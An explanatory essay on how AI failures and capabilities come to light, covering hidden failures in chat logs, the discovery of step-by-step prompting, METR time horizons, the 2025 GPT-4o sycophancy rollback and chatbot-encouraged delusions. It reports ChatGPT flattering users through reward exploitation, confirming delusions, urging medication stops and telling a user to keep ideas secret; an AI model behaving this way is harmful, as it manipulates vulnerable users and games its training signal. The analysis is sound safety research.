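Logs record what people typed, so the easiest failures to find are those that users complained about. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) also looked for failures that users didn't complain about, using 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. Three language models tagged signs of trouble in each conversation, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, used the tags to classify 63% of the conversations as failures. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failure was visible in 12%, and the signs were mixed in 9%.

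A company that monitored only complaints would therefore miss most failures. In some of the 79%, however, the user may have noticed the error and given up. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly without explanation. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never had the chance to object. When Potts and Sudhof considered only longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%.

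The conversations were also with models from 2023 and early 2024. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the original prompts to newer models, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the test almost guaranteed this because it used only single messages and no real users, so nobody could react to the new answers.

Who complains matters as much as how many people complain. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a model to rate how skilfully people used AI in about 21,000 conversations. The last two rows of the table combine the published rates.

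| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Visible failures per 100 conversations | 3 | 38 |
| Invisible failures per 100 conversations | 21 | 14 |

Fluent users attempted harder tasks and failed more often. They also made about 13 times as many complaints per conversation, so someone who counted complaints might direct all the help to them, even though the least fluent users had more failures that they didn't mention.

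Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers defined fluency. Their model rated users as more fluent if they questioned and refined the AI's answers, which also makes failures visible, so the two measures had to rise together to some extent. Each rating also covers only one conversation, so a skilled person who accepts a quick answer without comment could easily be rated a novice.

Even so, the pattern fits the diary study of blind users, whose low ratings tended to follow errors they could discover. Potts and Sudhof found that failures were most likely to be visible in software development, so complaints give better early warning about code than about health or history.

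### People missing from the logs

Product logs also leave out people who had access to a tool and never tried it, but an experiment can count them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) studied customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, some of whom received an optional AI assistant. It found that 17.9% of the agents who received the assistant never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat.

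The agents who used the AI tool more tended to be newer to the job and to have had lower customer ratings. Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. Heavy Copilot users, by contrast, wrote more complex requests and completed their tasks more often. Heavy use can therefore indicate skill in one setting and a need for help in another, so researchers who recruit power users should find out why those people use AI heavily.

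Public datasets have their own bias. WildChat's users found it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical ones. Even among users active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot's, while creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat's and 3.5% of Copilot's.

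Anthropic, on the other hand, describes WildChat as skewed towards casual and creative use. The two descriptions are compatible, because Anthropic was comparing WildChat with Claude, whose users do a lot of professional work, while Hicke and Tomlinson were comparing it with a search engine's chatbot. Neither comparison shows that WildChat is a good sample of everyone who uses AI.

Some apparent users in the WildChat logs are not people chatting. Conversations built on repeated templates make up 39% of the full collection that Hicke and Tomlinson examined. In their study of fluency, Potts and Sudhof traced two misleading trends to single sources. A recipe for writing image prompts went viral in 2023, and when it later disappeared, moderately skilled users seemed to be in decline. In 2025 somebody apparently connected WildChat's free service to a group chat in an online game, and the number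 of least skilled users rose sharply. Without reading the conversations, researchers could have mistaken either change for a social trend.

Researchers also have to guess which WildChat conversations belong to the same person. They usually rely on hashed IP addresses, so someone who changes networks looks like two people, and a whole household can look like one. This is a serious problem for studying adaptation but a much smaller one for counting topics.

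*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that no public collection of AI conversations is a random sample, and that ShareChat contains only conversations that users had made public through a link. People probably hold back their most sensitive conversations, as they do when donating their chat histories.

### Who controls the data

AI companies have far better usage data than anyone else, and they decide what to release. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company reports on how people use chatbots do not mention erotic content. Independent researchers can leave things out too. Potts and Sudhof removed sexually explicit conversations and attempts to get round the model's safeguards before they looked for failures. Early signs of harm might appear in both kinds of conversation.

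In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that Stanford researcher Anka Reuel complains "there is no independent source to corroborate" what the companies publish. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing datasets of conversations collected with users' consent. It covers 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

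The Observatory lets outsiders compare products, which no company's own report does. It is much less suited to following individuals, since it has only about five conversations per person, and it averages only about 470 conversations per model. If 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, the rate OpenAI estimated for a week of ChatGPT use, the collection would include three or four such people. That might be enough to notice the problem, but not to learn how it develops. The data end in 2025, so they are more useful for checking companies' claims about the past than for detecting anything new.

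In an Anthropic pilot, three groups of outside researchers each designed a study of roughly 250,000 recent conversations. Anthropic could object only on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidentiality or accuracy. A Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people delegated work that affected others or was hard to undo, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The finding depends on Claude's judgement of which tasks were consequential.

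The outside researchers had more freedom than readers of a company report, but they never saw the conversations, so they could not check the labels against them. The company also altered or withheld a few categories that described how users evaded its safeguards, and it found the arrangement slow and expensive to run.

Delay reduces the value of logs as a public warning. Anthropic published its February figures quickly, about six weeks after collecting them. Chatterji and colleagues took almost five months to publish data that ended in March 2026, and Hicke and Tomlinson published in 2026 on conversations from 2024. A company can see a change in its own logs within days, so it gets any early warning first, and the public has only whatever lead time remains when the company decides to publish.

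## Capabilities that users found before tests did, and the reverse

A company sees its usage logs before anyone else does, but users can publish what they notice. In the best-documented case, people playing a computer game found an ability of OpenAI's GPT-3 that the company's tests had missed, and posted about it on public forums.

### Arithmetic lessons in a fantasy game

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. In the company's tests, the model did badly at multiplication and at adding numbers of more than three digits. That July, AI Dungeon players were using a paid version of the game that ran on GPT-3. In this text adventure, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next, so players could put any character into a scene and ask that character anything.

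Some players asked for help with maths. The model got most problems wrong when they wanted the answer outright, but they could coax it into the right one by having a character work through the problem. A thread on the message board 4chan used Holo, a wolf goddess from a Japanese fantasy series. Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits early users of AI Dungeon and of OpenAI's developer service. (Gwern is an essayist who was among the first outsiders to test GPT-3 at length.)

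Suppose a player wants to know 17 × 24. The player writes into the story that Holo loves puzzles and will explain her working, then asks her what 17 × 20 is. She says 340. The player asks for 17 × 4, and she says 68. The player then asks her to add the two, and she says 408. Each question is much easier than the original, and the model can use the earlier answers because they stay in the text.

Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* gives no exact date for the 4chan threads. The earliest evidence there with a firm date is two posts from 17 July 2020 by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid, who had used the game to make GPT-3 split problems into steps and check possible answers one by one. On the same day, Gwern (2020) wrote that most of GPT-3's apparent failures had disappeared with a better prompt or better settings. That month, a reader's email in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020)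 described players getting code, translations and pharmacology lessons out of the game.

| | Date | Months after KaryoKleptid's posts |
|---|---|---|
| KaryoKleptid's posts | 17 July 2020 | 0 |
| First paper to describe the method | 15 February 2021 | 7 |
| Scratchpad paper | 30 November 2021 | 16 |
| Chain-of-thought paper | January 2022 | 18 |

Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (February 2021) credits KaryoKleptid but reports scores only for translation. The scratchpad paper was the first of the three papers to measure how much the steps helped, so users were 16 months ahead of tests.

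Researchers had been training models to write out intermediate reasoning steps since at least 2017, but players discovered that a general model could do it without that training. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) credits scratchpads to the 2021 paper, so an investigator who read only the academic literature would date the discovery more than a year too late.

### What the researchers measured

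In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then answers 86. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while among models with one, accuracy rose with model size.

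Nye and colleagues also tried a method closer to what the players had done. When they gave a large model four worked examples, with no further training, its accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed language models examples of solved word problems before giving them new ones. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an example that gave only the final answer, the model replied 27. After an example that included the reasoning, it worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Including reasoning in the examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems.

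Later in 2022, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google found that the examples were not always necessary. They raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 on multi-step arithmetic from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding an instruction to think step by step, according to *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024).

### How the first tests missed it

Most of the gap between what users found and what tests found comes from how the model was prompted. A language model writes one token at a time and does a fixed amount of computation for each. If its first token has to be the answer, it must solve the whole problem in one pass. Reynolds and McDonell compare this to making a person sit an exam without scratch paper. Test makers prefer immediate answers because software can mark them easily, but that format hid the model's ability to solve problems by writing out the steps first.

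Gwern offers a simple mathematical model of why steps help. If a problem has *n* steps and an AI gets each one right with probability *P*, it solves the problem with probability *P*ⁿ. For five steps, raising *P* from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 59% to 95%. So if a clearer prompt makes each step slightly more reliable, the AI can go from failing often to failing rarely.

Wei and colleagues tested other explanations on LaMDA, a Google model. They had it write a row of dots before answering, to see whether it only needed more computation, and give its reasoning after the answer, to see whether the examples merely reminded it of relevant facts. Neither change helped. Having it write only an equation helped with simpler problems but did little for GSM8K, where the model needed to write its reasoning in words before the answer.

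OpenAI's prompts had understated GPT-3's abilities in translation and word meaning as well as arithmetic. Reynolds and McDonell had a mid-sized GPT-3 model translate French into English and scored how closely its output matched human translations. OpenAI had reported a score of 22.4 without examples, and a plainer prompt that just labelled the two languages raised it to 33.3. GPT-3 had originally done worse than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to Gwern's *GPT-3*, better prompts raised its score above 70%.

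Gwern wrote that sampling a model's answers "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". This is a good rule for interpreting low benchmark scores, but enthusiasts who apply it without limit can excuse every failure, because there is always another prompt to try.

### Did the trick need better models?

A sceptic could say that the players' discovery mattered little until models improved. Wei and colleagues found that chains of thought helped only models with around 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Smaller models wrote fluent nonsense and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also tested a later version of GPT-3 than the one in the game.

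The early transcripts also support the sceptic. Reynolds and McDonell defined a function that multiplies a number by itself and asked GPT-3 to apply it twice to 3, splitting the problem into steps. GPT-3 correctly got 9 from the first application, but its final answer was 27 instead of 81. Robertson (2020), in *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, got the model to add up a list of numbers, but it made mistakes with large sums, and Robertson almost gave up several times. One reader tried the same approach without success. Another warned that the most popular demonstrations would be the ones where a person's help was hardest to see.

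AI Dungeon was also an unreliable way to test GPT-3. In August 2020 its creator, Nick Walton, revealed that the first reply to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2, which was meant to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3 (nickwalton00, 2020). Players who judged GPT-3 by that reply were therefore judging GPT-2. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used AI Dungeon to collect questions that GPT-3 would fail. When another researcher put those questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them.

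However, the players' model had 175 billion parameters, which was above the threshold. The model that Nye and colleagues tested on polynomials had 137 billion and no special training in reasoning, yet its accuracy more than doubled. It still got four problems in five wrong. The players had found a real ability, but it was too unreliable to be of much practical use, and the benchmarks correctly showed that GPT-3 could not be trusted with arithmetic.

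The discovery was much more valuable as advance notice of what later models would do. Developers now train reasoning models to write out a chain of thought unprompted. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell agrees that this improves results but warns that the text may not reflect what happens inside the model. The title of a 2026 paper by Woodruff and colleagues indicates how much models depend on a chain of thought. Without one, frontier models have an even chance of solving problems that take three minutes.

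### The argument from a million users

In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for thinking, notes that Wei and colleagues published their paper on the technique 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. He suggests that nobody may be able to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release. But users had found the technique in only about two months. Researchers took the rest of the time to pick up and test what users had already posted.

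Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, told a conference that a developer has to release a model to a million people before finding out some of what it can do, according to Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*. OpenAI discovered during training that GPT-3 could write Italian and Python, but learned from a user's tweet that the model could also build websites in JavaScript.

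The arithmetic supports Amodei's view. Suppose one person in 100,000 would think of the prompt that reveals an ability. A hundred testers would have a 0.1% chance of finding it, while a million users would almost certainly find it. Even if each tester were a hundred times as likely as a user to think of the prompt, the team's chance would be only about 10%. But this calculation assumes that whoever finds the ability recognises and reports it, and that reading another tester's notes doesn't make a tester more likely to think of the right prompt.

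It also includes only discoveries that turned out to be true. The email on Marginal Revolution that described the players' conversations so early also suggested that future textbooks might date the first artificial general intelligence to 2020 or 2021. In spring 2026, the experts surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) still placed that milestone in the future. A person who took the email seriously would have learned of a real ability but also believed a false alarm.

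Users may also have fewer abilities left to discover through simple prompting tricks. Telling the model to think step by step helped GPT-4 less than it had helped GPT-3, and reasoning models now reason this way by default, whereas players once had to prompt earlier models to do it. Today's users are more likely to find hidden abilities by connecting a model to new tools or by having several agents work together, which takes more skill than writing a fictional scene.

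### When tests came first

GPT-3 also provides an example of the reverse. Its best-known new ability was picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI measured this on a wide range of benchmarks and published the results in May 2020. Outsiders began using the model through OpenAI's developer service in June. OpenAI found the ability before users did because it had thought to test for it and at first was the only one with access to the model.

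For work that takes hours, the most widely followed measure is METR's time horizon, which the organisation introduced in March 2025. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *p* to 80% gives the stricter version:

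80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/k)

With a *k* of 0.86, chosen for illustration, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Both horizons refer to how long a task takes a person, and the model may finish much sooner.

On 20 April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, about what forecasters had expected for the end of the year. The record doubled in 18 days, but that interval reflects when METR published its tests, not how fast models were improving.

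Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, so such agents were new when METR published its first figures. Those figures already showed that the horizon had been growing exponentially for about six years. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers were turning down its second trial because they did not want to work without AI. The trend was therefore public about 11 months before there was good evidence that some developers had come to depend on these tools. This lead for testing is approximate because nobody knows exactly when the use of coding agents became widespread. The 2026 readings came too late to warn of that change.

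However, a more capable model is not necessarily more useful. When METR introduced its measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon METR had recorded, at about an hour. Yet the programmers in METR's first trial, who mainly used that model and its predecessor, worked more slowly with AI than without it. The tasks used for the measure have clear goals and need little background knowledge, unlike the programmers' own projects.

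### Gains that most users cannot see

The same curve helps explain why people may barely notice a large improvement. The table applies it to the two readings from spring 2026, again with *k* at 0.86.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours | Success with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96% | 98% |
| 8 hours | 49% | 64% |

Someone who uses AI for ten-minute jobs would see one fewer failure in about 60 attempts, a difference too small to notice without keeping records. Only people who hand over a whole day's work would see a clear difference.

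Capabilities in specialist fields are also harder for users to find. Most people never ask a chatbot to find a flaw in an encryption scheme or prove a theorem, and those who did could not tell a correct answer from a plausible one, whereas the players of AI Dungeon could check a multiplication with a calculator. Amodei raised the same problem at the conference, where he worried that a developer could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. A million ordinary users would be little help in finding that ability, because the few who looked for it might also be the ones who wanted to use it.

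### What experts can show

Experts who try models on their own problems are a third source of evidence. Like other users, they can attempt things that no benchmark includes. They also know which problems are hard, can often check the answer, and may be willing to spend weeks or a lot of money on a single attempt.

In early 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini assigned a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. According to the subtitle of his account, the humans then "(mostly) walked away". The work would take a skilled programmer far longer than an afternoon. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete 80% of the time. In April, after Carlini had published, the longest 80% horizon was still only 1.5 hours.

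The two results are compatible, because a large job can consist of many small ones. Suppose a compiler needs 200 pieces of work, and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time. If nobody checks the pieces, the chance that all 200 are right is about 4 in 100 billion billion. If a test catches every faulty piece and an agent tries again, the team finishes after about 250 attempts on average. Compilers suit this approach well, since a programmer can compile known programs and see whether they run. The benchmark had indicated that agents could do the pieces, but an expert had to organise the work so that the pieces added up to a compiler.

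Real projects are harder than the calculation implies, because pieces can pass their own tests and still not fit together. But an investigator might use it with a time horizon to guess where experts will succeed next. The most promising jobs are long ones that divide into short tasks with easy, reliable checks. The horizon is a poor guide to a legal strategy or a five-year study of patients, because neither divides that way.

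A published success shows that something is possible but not how often it works. Experts rarely write up failed projects, and companies have good reason to publicise successful ones. It can also be hard to separate the model's contribution from the expert's, as it was with the players who guided GPT-3 through a sum. Before treating such a result as evidence that a model can do something reliably, a researcher would want to know how many attempts failed, how much help people gave and whether somebody else could repeat it.

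### When each source leads

Users are most likely to find a capability before tests do when a model has just become available to a large public, when the capability depends on unusual prompting, and when an amateur can check the result. All three conditions held in July 2020, but the discovery gave useful early warning only to people who read the right forums, and for more than a year hardly any of them ran benchmarks.

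Testers have the advantage over users when someone has already thought of an ability and can measure it before release. They are also much better at detecting a change in how strong an ability is. Users' impressions could not have distinguished a time horizon of 1.5 hours from one of three hours.

Experts tend to discover capabilities first when attempts are expensive and few people can judge the answer, provided they have access to the newest models. A developer's own researchers usually get that access first, so outsiders may learn of a discovery only when the company chooses to announce it.

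## Testers' impressions and case reports: flattery and delusions

People who test a model before release can also notice problems that its scores don't reveal. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that a planned ChatGPT update was slightly off, although it had done well on the company's measurements. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days because users found it absurdly flattering. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. By the end of that year, psychiatrists were publishing accounts of patients whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged.

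### The GPT-4o update, day by day

The update was to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked each new version. It ran offline evaluations (benchmarks of skills such as maths and coding) and safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. It also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, which staff called a "vibe check".

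*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, did best in A/B tests, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too prone to prolonging conversations and praised users extravagantly.

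The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Either way, the company gave good metrics more weight than a few people's unease.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
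|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing HH |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and users start complaining about flattery |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and, late that night, changes ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
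| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed one |

One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI decided to withdraw the release about three days after it began. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### How approval became flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

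An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal rates an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs rate them at 0.3 and 0.7. If the thumbs have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.7w

The honest answer scores higher until *w* reaches one third. Beyond that point, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher by the same margin. A small change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

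Nathan Lambert, a specialist in this kind of training, suspects that OpenAI trained a second model to predict whether users would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that ChatGPT then learned to exploit that model. Users usually click thumbs-down out of frustration, but Lambert (2025) wonders in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* who regularly clicks thumbs-up. If they are mostly people who enjoy praise, thumbs-up ratings reflect their tastes more than everyone else's.

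The A/B test was a poor check on this training because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Flattery that raised the reward during training would probably raise the test result too. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, so the company had little chance of finding a problem that arose only when it combined them.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and A/B results look good. It also promised better A/B tests, a trial phase for volunteers and release notes that describe known limitations.

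### Tests that existed and users who approved

Laboratories already had ways to test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher identified the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work was part of the decision to launch.

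The lead time therefore depends on what counts as the first test. Counting from Anthropic's evaluation, formal testing was more than two years ahead of users. But OpenAI had not run a sycophancy test on HH before launch, so users were the first outside the company to detect the fault in that version. For people using ChatGPT that weekend, the missing test mattered more than the earlier evaluation, because a sycophancy test could not warn them about HH unless someone ran it on HH.

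The older tests might also have missed some problems. One of them, SycEval, measures whether a model changes its answer when the user disputes it. In about 15% of cases, models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Users of HH complained about a broader problem. OpenAI acknowledged that HH also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which a model could do without getting any facts wrong.

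Ordinary users had liked HH in the A/B test. They saw its replies in their own conversations, where praise is pleasant and easy to believe. The complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users, who could compare examples in public and write prompts meant to catch flattery, such as the cereal cafe. Neither group was a random sample, and OpenAI has not published the share of all users who disliked the update.

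Complaints can also push a company in the wrong direction. If OpenAI had followed its loudest users, it would have reduced the flattery in April 2025 and brought it back in August. That August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. Some users said GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. By October, the company was offering a choice of friendlier personalities.

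Users were also much better at noticing a sudden change than a gradual one. The version OpenAI restored on 28 April, a late March update known as GG, was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, though OpenAI described it as more balanced. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. The public outcry ended the worst of the flattery, but GG, with its milder form, remained the default for months.

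Willison (2025), a programmer who wrote about OpenAI's explanation, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. That criticism is fair in this case, but it doesn't show that developers should usually defer to testers. Lambert points out that models often feel strange and that testers find it hard to say why. To know how much weight to give these impressions, OpenAI would have to count how often its testers objected to an update that turned out to be fine. It has not published such a count.

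### From a hypothesis to press reports

The first sign of a more serious problem had come from satisfied users. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI was then searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not for psychological distress.

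In a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had already argued that chatbots could bring on delusions (false beliefs that resist evidence) in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that a chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine, and that it readily confirms far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases, so he made up examples, such as someone who believes they have devised a plan to save the planet with ChatGPT's help.

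Accounts from real people spread in spring 2025. A teacher described on Reddit how her partner had come to see ChatGPT as a divine guide, and Rolling Stone covered the story. The New York Times reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT whether reality was a simulation. It told him that he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake others, and encouraged him to stop taking his medication. At one point he talked to it for up to 16 hours a day. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that monthly views of Østergaard's editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June.

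Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues reviewed 17 cases that the press described in detail between April and June 2025. They found three themes: a spiritual awakening or mission, a belief that the chatbot was conscious or godlike, and romantic attachment. In several cases, people started by using the chatbot for everyday tasks, came to trust it, and moved on to personal or philosophical questions. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, adds that the cases involved clear delusions but not the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of schizophrenia.

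Journalists choose cases that make good stories, so these themes may be more common in newspapers than among patients. The reviewers could not examine anyone or establish who had been at risk beforehand. But a later Anthropic study that Willison quotes supports one of the themes. Spirituality was among the subjects on which Claude flattered people most. The researchers found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

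### The first benchmarks

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 17 September 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, one of the first benchmarks for this problem. It has 16 scripted conversations of twelve turns each. The simulated user begins by expressing loneliness or curiosity, then mentions an odd idea, becomes convinced of it and finally asks for help with something dangerous. Half the scripts state the delusion and the harmful intention openly, and the other half disguise them. The paper's example of a disguised request is someone who has just lost a job asking about tall bridges in New York.

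Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the replies. For delusions, a reply scored 0 if the chatbot challenged the belief, 1 if it carried on without confirming or denying it, and 2 if it agreed or elaborated. GPT-4o-mini also rated help with harmful requests on a similar scale and counted how often the chatbot suggested professional or social support, up to six times per conversation. The table lists four of the eight models.

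| Model | Confirmed delusions (0 to 2) | Helped with harm (0 to 2) | Suggested support (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

Models did significantly worse on the disguised scripts. Au Yeung and colleagues conclude that models have a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions, but the average score of 0.91 is close to neutral, so the conclusion depends on counting a neutral reply as a failure. The differences between models are more informative. The best model rarely confirmed a delusion and almost never helped with harm, which indicates that developers could already avoid much of this behaviour.

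The benchmark's scripts are modelled on the reported cases, so it followed users' accounts. It appeared about six months after the emails to OpenAI and between four and five months after the first press reports. Any earlier formal test would shorten those gaps. Østergaard's hypothesis preceded the benchmark by about two years, and a developer could have written similar scripts from his invented examples without waiting for anyone to fall ill. As with emotional dependence on companion chatbots, the delay was partly a failure to act on what experts had foreseen.

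OpenAI was slower to develop its own tests. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 that August. In October, OpenAI reported results from more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the August version. OpenAI had selected conversations likely to cause failures, so the 27% is not an estimate of how the August version treated typical users. The results do suggest that a model OpenAI had released as safer still had serious faults that a suitable test could find.

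Newer tests are designed to imitate long conversations more closely. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises earlier designs for failing to capture how delusions build up, and includes delusions about the AI itself. But like ImpactBench, these tests all use simulated users.

### What doctors saw in individual patients

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old American medical professional with no history of psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and asked it to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full copy of his consciousness was impossible. But it also told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging, and later reassured her that she was not crazy. Within hours she was in hospital, convinced that she could communicate with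 her brother.

The doctors could read her chat logs, so they did not have to rely on her memory or a journalist's summary. The logs show that ChatGPT encouraged the delusion, but not that it started it. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had a history of depression and anxiety. Three months later she relapsed, after going back to the stimulant and the chatbot, stopping her antipsychotic medicine and losing sleep while traveling. Because these possible causes coincided, the relapse doesn't help to separate them. She was by then using GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, but this did not prevent the relapse.

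Other cases have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had exchanged thousands of messages with it over three months, but when she arrived at hospital she also had a fever and had not slept for a week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania followed drug use. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

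The case of a Danish student is stronger evidence that a chatbot can contribute to a new illness. He was in his twenties, took no drugs, and had no personal or family history of mental illness. In spring 2025, after uploading about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT, he became convinced over several weeks that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market. ChatGPT consistently agreed with him and urged him to keep his ideas from people who would not understand. He recovered and was working full time seven months after leaving hospital. He is certain he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, but he had also been under heavy strain from his thesis and serious illness in his family.

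The patient mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the hospital, but the staff did not pursue it. About six months later, he read in a newspaper that no Danish cases had come to light, and he contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the full log only after that. Press coverage can therefore uncover real cases, but it also raises the number of known cases even when the true number has not changed.

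### Counting the cases

Case reports describe people who were harmed but don't give the total number of users they came from. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These are serious harms, but a regulator can't tell from the count whether the chatbot made such crises more common.

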